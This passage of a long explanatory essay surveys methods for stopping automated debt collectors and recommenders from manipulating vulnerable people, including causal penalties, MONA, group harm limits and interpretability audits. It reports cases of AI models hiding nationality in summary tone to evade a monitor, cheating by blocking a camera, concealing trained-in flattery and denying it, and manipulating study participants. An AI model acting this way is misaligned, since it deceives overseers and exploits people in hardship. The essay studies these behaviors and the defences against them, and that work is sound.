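Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they had certain tastes. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed users toward those tastes. The penalty kept them closer to where they had started, but engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the penalized system was trained to raise that total. More encouragingly, the total also rose, from 3.36 to 15.52, when the software had to train on a model of users learned from their past choices.

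The method's main weakness is that inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices. A debtor who pays after a warning may have decided that the debt matters more than other bills, or may just be afraid, and the payment record is the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues also did not test the method on real users, and a random recommender only crudely approximates how people's tastes would develop on their own.

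A retention team could give a small group of customers random or plain offers for several months, then compare their spending, hours of use and stated wishes with everyone else's. A debt collector would need to know which bills people put first and how willing they are to borrow, before contact and some months later, and could compare the changes with those in people who got only a plain reminder. Researchers have begun to measure such changes in real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the US, the UK and India that tracked how conversations with an AI changed participants' beliefs and behavior, including in finance.

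It is harder to decide whether to judge the result by a person's old preferences or their new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models how the same event can score well by someone's new preferences and badly by their old ones, and shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence when this happens. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that any interaction changes them. They would therefore allow changes that people endorse on reflection and limit manipulation. This suits a gambler who craves the next bet but also wants to quit, since keeping their preferences fixed would preserve the craving. But it gives a company more to measure, because a click can show what someone wants without showing whether they endorse wanting it.

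### Giving no credit for changing a state of mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids having to decide which preferences are good. It calls part of a situation "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A debtor's fear would fit this definition.

The method starts with a causal diagram. In a diagram for debt collection, one path runs from the message to the debtor's options, such as smaller installments, and on to payment. Another runs from the message to fear and on to payment. Training cuts the link between the message and fear, so the system gets no credit for payments that come from added fear. Formally, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest

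$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have been after a default action $\bar a$, such as a plain reminder.

In the earlier example with two debtors, a warning brought in £45 from the debtor in hardship, while a payment plan brought in £20. If the warning would have brought in only £15 without the added fear, a system trained this way would offer the plan.

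One of the tests is a small game in which an agent gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream cone by a short path and 1 point for reaching it by a long one. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it is trained as if the person will stay where they are whatever the agent does. But if the person is already in the river for another reason, this agent takes the short path.

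That last result is a serious limitation for debt collection. A collector trained this way would have no incentive to frighten a calm debtor, but it could still press harder on someone already frightened by a layoff or another lender's letter. Much of the harm in collections comes from exploiting hardship that the collector didn't cause, and preventing that would take a separate limit, such as an action mask.

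The other test simulated a service that recommends articles. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive to cause harm doesn't prevent harm that happens as a side effect.

A lender would have to measure fear, perhaps by surveying debtors after different messages, and estimate how much of each payment resulted from it. A randomized trial of warnings would measure their total effect, but not the part that came through fear. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments can't isolate such effects without further assumptions. The lender would also have to decide which states of mind are delicate. If every belief counted as delicate, the system would get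 no reward even for a polite reminder.

A simpler alternative is shielding, in which software monitors for an unsafe policy and replaces it with a safe one. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) compared shielding with path-specific objectives in two simple games. A shield requires a test for which policies are unsafe, but no causal model of fear.

### Short horizons and human approval

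A more recent method cuts the link between an action and all later rewards, so designers don't have to pick out the delicate parts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, name it after "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this judgment without seeing what the action led to.

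A short horizon on its own would make a debt-collection system worse. In the earlier example, a short-sighted system chose the stern demand that brought in £30 today over the payment plan. If a reviewer expects the plan to work and scores it 45 and the demand 0, the system offers the plan. The foresight comes from the reviewer, and the system gains nothing from long-term tactics that the reviewer doesn't recognize as useful.

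Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in that text. The data were deliberately biased so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time.

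With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the monitor's penalties and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and swapping applicants' nationalities didn't affect its decisions.

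The protection failed when approval depended on results. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision was correct. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. A lender could have the same problem if it let reviewers see which messages had brought in money before scoring them.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Many collection tactics work this way, since one alarming text can produce a payment the same evening. A lender could leave the payment out of $r^I$ and train on approval alone, but preventing such tactics would then depend entirely on the reviewers, who may approve the alarming text if their own pay depends on collections.

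No lender could have people review millions of messages, so it would probably train a second model to imitate the reviewers. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this kind of learned approval in another of the original test settings, a grid game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games under ordinary training and in none under MONA with exact approval. With the best learned approval model, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. An agent that rarely does anything useful has also had little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't establish whether learned approval is safe.

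A debt collector would have to record reviewers' judgments of proposed messages, along with each debtor's file, before anyone knew whether the debtor paid. It should also check some of those judgments against what later happened to the debtors, but not use the results as a reward.

### Harm limits for groups and individuals

The three proposals so far try to remove an incentive to influence people badly. Another approach is to leave the reward as it is and limit the harm to each group. Most research on constrained reinforcement learning caps the average harm across everyone. As the earlier example showed, a cap of £1 per debtor can permit a £50 loss for every person in hardship, if they make up only 2% of customers. A group limit instead requires

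$$H_g(\pi) \le h \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $H_g(\pi)$ is the average harm to group $g$ under policy $\pi$. With the same £1 cap on people in hardship, the lender could warn at most 2% of them. Among 20 people, that means none, and signing up more customers with savings wouldn't loosen the limit.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, put a floor under each group's reward. Their software can also maximize the reward of the worst-off group,

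$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\, V^g(\pi),$$

where $V^g(\pi)$ is the reward that goes to group $g$. One part of the software finds the group doing worst and increases the weight on its reward, and the other part retrains the policy. They repeat this until the policy settles.

In a collections system, $V^g$ has to measure how debtors fare. If a lender used payments instead, the floor would force the system to collect more from the group that paid least, which is likely to be the poorest.

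The method can handle overlapping groups, which matters because a policy may treat disabled people and young people acceptably on average but treat young disabled people badly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, too many to check by hand. Eaton and colleagues noticed that their software produces a mixture of policies, so a generous policy could offset a harmful one in the average. They suggest counting only the shortfalls, so that good treatment in March doesn't offset harm in April.

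Their test used a small artificial network in which some locations gave more reward than others. An ordinary policy moved to the group of locations with the highest reward and stayed there. With a floor, every group soon received the minimum, but raising the floor reduced the total reward. The loss need not be large. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied how to divide limited outreach, such as health workers' contact with patients. In their simulations, putting the worst-off group first could make results several times more equitable "without drastic sacrifices to utility".

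Limiting the gap between groups is less suitable because a lender could close the gap by treating everyone badly. But *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers one useful idea, which is to start with a policy that already meets the limit and explore cautiously from there. A lender could start by offering everyone a repayment plan.

Group limits require knowing who belongs to each group, and lenders often don't know who is in hardship. Small groups also make harm hard to rule out. If none of 20 people in hardship missed the rent after a new message, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. For training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces a plain limit on harm with one that must hold with high probability. Under such a rule, the lender couldn't treat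 those 20 cases as proof that the message was safe.

A group average can still hide harm to individuals. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes comparing the whole range of outcomes among similar people. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how likely an action is to leave a person worse off than a reference action $a'$ would have, and subtract a penalty:

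$$R(a) = Y(a) - \beta\,\Pr\left(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\right),$$

where $Y$ is the person's outcome, $x$ is what the system knows about them and $\beta$ is the weight on harm. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, the penalty cut the estimated harm rate from 27% to between 7% and 13%, depending on the settings. The average outcome fell by between 6% and 19%.

In medicine, the benefit and the harm both fall on the patient. A lender would have to measure the benefit by payments and the harm by the debtor's finances, with a payment plan as the reference action. The harm rate also depends on an assumption that nobody can test. Suppose half of a group would miss the rent after a warning, and half would miss it after a plan. If they are the same people, sending a warning instead of a plan causes no one to miss the rent, but if they are different people, it causes half the group to miss it. Each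 person gets only one of the two messages, so even a perfect experiment can't show which is true. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions to see how much the result depends on them.

### Hiding vulnerability from the system

If a company deletes its vulnerability data, its software can still exploit vulnerable people when other data contain the same information. In an earlier example, several missed payments and a declined card identified 80% of the debtors in hardship without any record of hardship. The MONA experiment is more worrying because the model that wrote the summaries had an incentive to pass on the hidden nationality.

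Deleting the data also removes the means of protection, because masks and auditors both need a record of who is in hardship.

Restricting access still makes sense, because a marketing team that can look up who has a gambling problem may use the information to sell. A lender could send the hardship flag to the auditors and the program that applies the masks, but withhold it from the part that learns which message earns most. The learning part could still infer hardship from missed payments, but the mask would block the warning for anyone with a flag.

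### Rewarding affordable plans that people complete

Changing what counts as success is more promising. If a collection system is rewarded only when a debtor completes a repayment plan that leaves enough for rent and food, it gains nothing from a promise the debtor can't keep. When the plan is completed, the creditor gets paid and the debtor clears the debt without missing other bills. The creditor would need to know debtors' income and essential spending, and to wait months for results. It could use early signs, such as payment of the third installment, as long as it checked that they predicted completion.

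The system may avoid the people least likely to finish a repayment plan. In a hypothetical example, a lender has two groups of 100 debtors and enough staff to support 100 plans.

| | Clear the debt with a supported plan | Clear it anyway | Extra people who clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Poorest | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Suppose a lender can offer supported repayment plans either to people with steady incomes or to the poorest borrowers. Support would raise the number who clear their debts from 70 to 80 in the first group and from 5 to 30 in the second. A system rewarded for each completed supported plan would choose the first group and score 80 instead of 30, even though supporting the poorest would lead more people to clear their debts in total (100 instead of 85). A reward based on the extra completions due to support would favor the poorest, but the lender would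 need a comparison group to estimate that number. Some people can't afford any plan, so the lender should also count a suitable pause or a referral to debt advice as a success, or require the system to offer one.

It also matters how the reward combines the lender's interests with the debtor's. Wang and colleagues found that faster and fuller recovery often goes with worse finances for the debtor. They calculate a recovery index and a debtor's health index, then combine the two with a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 for recovery and 0.1 for the debtor's health give 0.18, while an ordinary average gives 0.5. DebtGPT's reward was a weighted sum of the creditor's terms and the debtor's experience, so a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other. The harmonic mean largely prevents this, but if a lender applied it to averages over all debtors, a few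 people in serious financial trouble would barely change the result.

### Are such limits paternalistic?

Limits on the system's methods still let adults decide for themselves how to deal with their debts and which apps to use. For example, a debtor whose lender can't send frightening texts can still pay the whole debt today. The objection that adults should make these decisions themselves therefore has little force against such limits.

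This objection is stronger against preference-shift penalties, which apply to any unfamiliar change. A person learning to save, for example, may want an app to change their habits. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies. A company could reduce the problem by exempting changes the customer asked for before the system began to influence them.

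An affordability test can also be paternalistic, because a debtor may prefer to live on very little for three months to be rid of a debt. The lender could offer the affordable plan first and let the debtor choose a faster one. The system would earn no extra reward for the faster plan, so its training would not encourage it to push debtors toward that plan.

### Do limits on collection raise the cost of credit?

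Lenders also argue that if they recover less from people who default, other borrowers will get less credit or pay more for it. Research on US state laws gives this some support, though estimates of the size of the effect differ.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes restrictions on debt collection, cites a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in *Restrictions on Debt Collection Impede Access to Credit*. The study found that each additional restriction reduced the number of collectors per person by 15.9% and new revolving credit lines, such as credit cards, by 2.2%. *Further Debate About Debt Collection Reform and Credit Availability* (2016), a post on the legal scholars' blog Credit Slips, mentions the same study but expresses doubt that collection reform has much effect in the long run, and notes that solid research was sparse.

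Later work reached different conclusions. In *The effect of debt collection laws on access to credit*, Romeo and Sandler (2021) used detailed data on new credit card accounts to study four recent state laws and regulations. They found that the restrictions reduced access to cards and raised interest rates, but only very slightly. Individual lenders responded differently from one another, which helps explain why the market as a whole changed so little.

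*Less Mainstream Credit, More Payday Borrowing?* (Fonseca, 2023) compares people in states that tightened their debt collection rules with people in neighboring states that didn't. The restrictions reduced access to mainstream credit and increased borrowing from payday lenders, whose annual interest rates can reach several hundred percent. *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019) estimates that payday loans double the rate of personal bankruptcy. Together, these findings are the best evidence for the lenders' objection, because they suggest that a rule protecting people who have already defaulted could hurt others who can no longer get a credit card.

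These studies cover laws that restrict collectors in general, so their results may not apply to a narrow limit on software. In the example with two debtors, offering everyone a plan cost the lender less than 1% of what it collected, which would hardly affect the price of a loan. Banning all contact with people in arrears would cost far more. A limit on new software may also only reduce the lender's gain from it, leaving the lender no worse off than before it bought the system. Lenders could test the objection by running the limited and unlimited versions on random groups of accounts and publishing the difference in repayment. They would need to rule out plainly harmful actions in both versions.

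## Whether interpretability catches manipulative policies

A lender that adopts any of these limits still has to find out whether its trained collection system presses harder on people in distress. Interpretability, the study of why a model acts as it does, offers several tools for this, but the ones a lender can use depend on how it built the system.

If the policy is a list of rules, an auditor can read it to find the conditions that lead to a warning. If the policy is unreadable but uses named inputs, such as the balance and the number of missed payments, software can estimate how much each input affected a decision. If the collector is a language model, researchers can also inspect its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a message. From these, they might find that the model had represented the debtor as afraid just before it mentioned court, even if the word "afraid"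 never came up.

### A readable rule can still exploit people

Suppose a lender's policy contains this rule: "If the customer checks their balance more than three times a day, send an urgent warning. Otherwise, offer a payment plan." The rule is easy to understand and doesn't mention hardship. But people who are short of money may check their balance often out of worry, so the rule could send them urgent warnings instead of offering them payment plans.

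The payments and losses below come from the earlier example with two debtors, and the number of people who often check their balance is invented. The lender has 1,000 debtors, 20 of them in hardship.

| | In hardship | Has savings |
|---|---|---|
| Check often and get the warning | 15 of 20 | 45 of 980 |
| Change in payments compared with offering a plan | +£375 | −£225 |
| Cost to the debtors | £750 | £0 |

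Three-quarters of the people who get the warning have savings, yet the rule earns the lender an extra £150 and costs the 15 people in hardship five times as much. A reader couldn't tell this from the rule's wording. Similarly, the published conditions for segment 212 in New York's tax system fit both evaders and people whose shops had failed.

An auditor would learn more from the payment estimates behind the rule. Here, the average payment among people who check often is £52.50 after a warning and £50 after the offer of a plan, while nearly everyone else pays more when offered a plan. The auditor can use this reversal to decide which customers to ask about rent and food, though it doesn't prove exploitation.

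### Finding the inputs behind a decision

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools on 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A lender's file on a borrower has much the same form, and the decision would be whether to send a warning.

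Some of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Others learned to give a false explanation based on fields that did not affect the decision, and the rest had no training in explaining their decisions. An auditing program received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases.

| What the auditing program received | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
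|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. When they were missing or false, the most useful tools were gradient methods, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each field. The simplest one gives field $i$ the score

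$$s_i = \sum_{t \in i} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and $e_t$ is the numerical form of each piece of text in the field. Relevance patching is a refined version. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. One of these was the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools responded mainly to which field they were reading, whether or not it affected the decision.

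Gradient methods identified the right fields better than their 3 to 5 point gain in accuracy suggests. For models without a trained explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming those fields from 62 to 78 out of 100. But the program then often got the cutoffs wrong, and when the rule used four fields, every method predicted only 57 to 61% of decisions correctly.

For a lender, naming the right fields may be enough to start an investigation. A collector might tell customers that it sent a warning because their account was 60 days overdue, while a gradient method showed that balance checks influenced the decision more. But the auditor would still have to find out what frequent balance checks indicate about a customer. Free text, such as collectors' notes, is harder to audit because it has no named fields to rank.

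The way researchers train such test models affects which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the published Pando models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and retrained 80 of the models with a different method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damaged test models.

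### Models trained to hide their behavior

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could discover behavior that a model had learned to conceal. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattering users, deferring to users who were wrong, and steering conversations so that the user became emotionally attached.

Each behavior had four versions, for a total of 56 models. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess. Some learned only from examples of good denials, while others learned from both denials and confessions through KTO, which Williams and colleagues used with thumbs-up ratings.

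The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Target continues many pieces of plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
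| Target writes the user's side of many conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Target completes many replies that the auditor has begun | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. They worked well because another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

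White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped with only one of the four kinds of training:

| Source of the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Denials only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Denials only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. But KTO taught these models to conceal a behavior they already had, so the results don't show whether a chatbot that learns manipulation from approval ratings would be as hard to audit.

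The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat, because the models flattered or bonded with almost anyone. A companion app that acts clingy toward every user should be just as easy to catch. A debt-collection system that frightens only people in distress is more like another AuditBench model, which gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped.

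Having the model write the user's messages worked. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could try the same technique on a debt-collection model. If the debtors it invented kept mentioning a lost job, the auditor could test whether the model treats people who have lost their jobs differently. The technique might also have helped with Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice.

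Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditing agent failed to use. Others produced misleading evidence, since models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have. A stronger agent might use the same tools more effectively.

### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

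1. The auditor runs the target model on a message and copies activations from one of its middle layers.
2. The software adds each copied activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same size: $h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, v / \lVert v \rVert$.
3. The auditor asks a question in plain English, such as "Is this person short of money?"

The oracle learned from about a million examples, such as judging whether a text was positive or predicting the words just before or after a passage. None of these examples came from models with secrets, but the oracle still matched or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. In another, where models followed hidden instructions,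 the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

Two of the results bear more directly on debt collection. Some of the models had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, and the oracle revealed this assumption better than earlier internal tools did. It also detected that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated to money. Asking the oracle a similar question might reveal that a debt-collection model had inferred hardship from a debtor's messages.

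The oracle is often wrong, though, and it is just as likely to give an answer when the evidence is weak. Even a correct answer that the policy infers hardship would not show whether the policy is manipulative, because a collector might infer hardship to offer a payment plan.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had a strong language model read a conversation and predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a target model's behavior. Nobody had planted the behavior being predicted. The predictions were no better when the language model could use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

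A planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of natural behavior is usually in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. The descriptions of activations usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of cases where the edit changed the behavior. A debtor's distress is also visible in the conversation, so an auditor of an automated collector would have a similar problem.

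None of these experiments tested a deployed debt collector. Tatsat and Shater work at Barclays, a bank, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses public data about AI agents calling software tools. The paper's monitor uses an agent's activations just before an action to estimate whether that action is low, medium or high risk. A lender could use something similar to hold back a legal threat until an employee had checked it. However, the high-risk category includes sending messages to people outside the company, so the monitor wouldn't separate a cruel message from a kind one.

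### Changing only the signs of hardship

An auditor can also test the system's behavior directly, without examining its activations, by changing only the signs of hardship in an account and checking whether the system's action changes. If the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, one run of each version is enough. A language model's replies vary between runs, so the auditor has to run each version repeatedly and compare how often each action occurs.

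*Would This Change Your Answer?* automates such comparisons, using 30 replies to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The story stayed a comedy when the user's phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" was changed to "I love being accepted", so the original phrase was the cause. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a lender could afford thousands.

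In this invented example, an auditor collects 100 replies to each version of a debtor's account:

| Version of the account | Replies that threaten court |
|---|---|
| Says she has lost her job; card declined; three missed payments | 62 |
| Doesn't mention her job; card declined; three missed payments | 58 |
| Doesn't mention her job; card not declined; three missed payments | 21 |

Removing the sentence about the job makes little difference, but the declined card has a larger effect, so an auditor who tested only the job sentence might conclude that hardship doesn't matter. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes the same weakness in tests for gender bias, where a model can seem fair when only the openly gendered words change but still respond to other words associated with men or women.

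Their solution is to change the concept inside the model. They find the direction $v$ in the activations that corresponds to gender, remove whatever amount $\rho$ of it is already present, and add a chosen amount $\lambda$:

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v,$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the same direction scaled to length one. If the decision moves as $\lambda$ changes, it depends on the concept, even though the text is the same. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring, the method found substantial dependence on protected traits, sometimes where ordinary swaps had shown little or none. A different way of changing the text supported the finding that the ordinary swaps had missed real bias.

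This is the best argument here for giving auditors access to a model's internals. A lender could try the method on hardship, which often shows through many weak signs that are hard to edit all at once. But Cyberey and colleagues did not test hardship, and an auditor would have to check that the direction represented hardship rather than, say, the size of the debt.

However the auditor makes the swap, a difference in the system's action doesn't prove exploitation. A good collector should treat someone who has lost her job differently, by offering a pause or a smaller payment. A harsher action is worrying, but the lender may reply that a declined card is a legitimate sign that an account needs attention. The auditor could then check whether the same sign also makes the system offer more help, or only send more warnings.

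Some tactics also appear late in a conversation, after the debtor has refused twice. To catch them, the auditor has to continue each version to the end, probably with a language model playing the debtor.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

A swap test shows who gets a threatening reply, but not how the reply affects them. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured replies and their effects separately, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants.

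In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds, and divided the money again. They could also invest a small bonus they believed was real. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards that favored one fund.

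In the studies about public policy, the researchers counted uses of eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. A company that gives its collection system a target without telling it to pressure people should therefore still check whether it does.

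The model told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the model given only a goal, but it was often no more effective. In the policy studies, the two models' results didn't differ significantly. In finance, where the AI had its largest effects, both made people more likely than the control group to switch funds and to invest the bonus, with no significant difference between the two. The model told to manipulate did better only at strengthening a preference people already held or at moving those who had none.

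Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions. The model may have used these appeals more on participants who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear is ineffective. A lender's threat is also more believable than a chatbot's because the lender can sue.

A lender therefore needs to track threatening phrases, repayment and some measure of harm, because the number of threatening phrases is a poor measure of how much a collector changes what people do, and repayment figures don't capture well how it treats them. The DeepMind experiments avoided real harm for ethical reasons and left the study of vulnerable people to future research. Results in India also differed from those in the US and the UK on most measures, so a test on one population may not hold for another. Simulated participants drew more manipulative replies from the model than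 real ones did, which is a reason to check simulated conversations against real ones.

### What a random sample misses

A lender can also search its real conversations for manipulation, but rare cases are easy to miss. Suppose 1% of a collector's conversations are manipulative. The chance that 200 random transcripts contain none is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

About one audit in eight would find no manipulative conversations, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. Reviewers would need to sample 299 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

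Software can read every transcript, but then false alarms become the problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15.$$

In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and raise 4,950 false alarms.

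*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested language models as detectors of ten kinds of covert influence, including emotional and commercial manipulation. When the instructions described what to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At those rates, if 1% of conversations were manipulative, only about 8% of the conversations it flagged would be manipulative. Without a description, OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3% of the other replies but missed 52% of the manipulative ones. The newer GPT-5.4 wasn't consistently better than GPT-4.1. The manipulation in these tests was fairly obvious, and each example was a single reply.

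Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU AI Act's, are hard to enforce with current methods. Their conclusion is convincing for a general chatbot, which could manipulate anyone about anything. An auditor of a debt collector has a narrower job because the likely tactics and the people most at risk are known.

Suppose all the manipulation happens to the 2% of debtors in hardship, in half of their conversations. In an earlier example, 40% of the people with several missed payments and a declined card were in hardship. With the same detector, the auditor's results would depend heavily on which conversations it checked:

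| Conversations checked | Share that are manipulative | Expected number in 200 transcripts | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random debtors | 1% | 2 | 15% |
| Debtors with missed payments and a declined card | 20% | 40 | 82% |
| Debtors known to be in hardship | 50% | 100 | 95% |

The signs that let a collector find people in hardship can also help an auditor find them, even if the lender has never recorded who they are. Some people in hardship won't show these signs, so the auditor should still read some random transcripts. The auditor could then rerun each flagged conversation without the signs of hardship, to check whether the collector is harsh with everyone or only with people in trouble.
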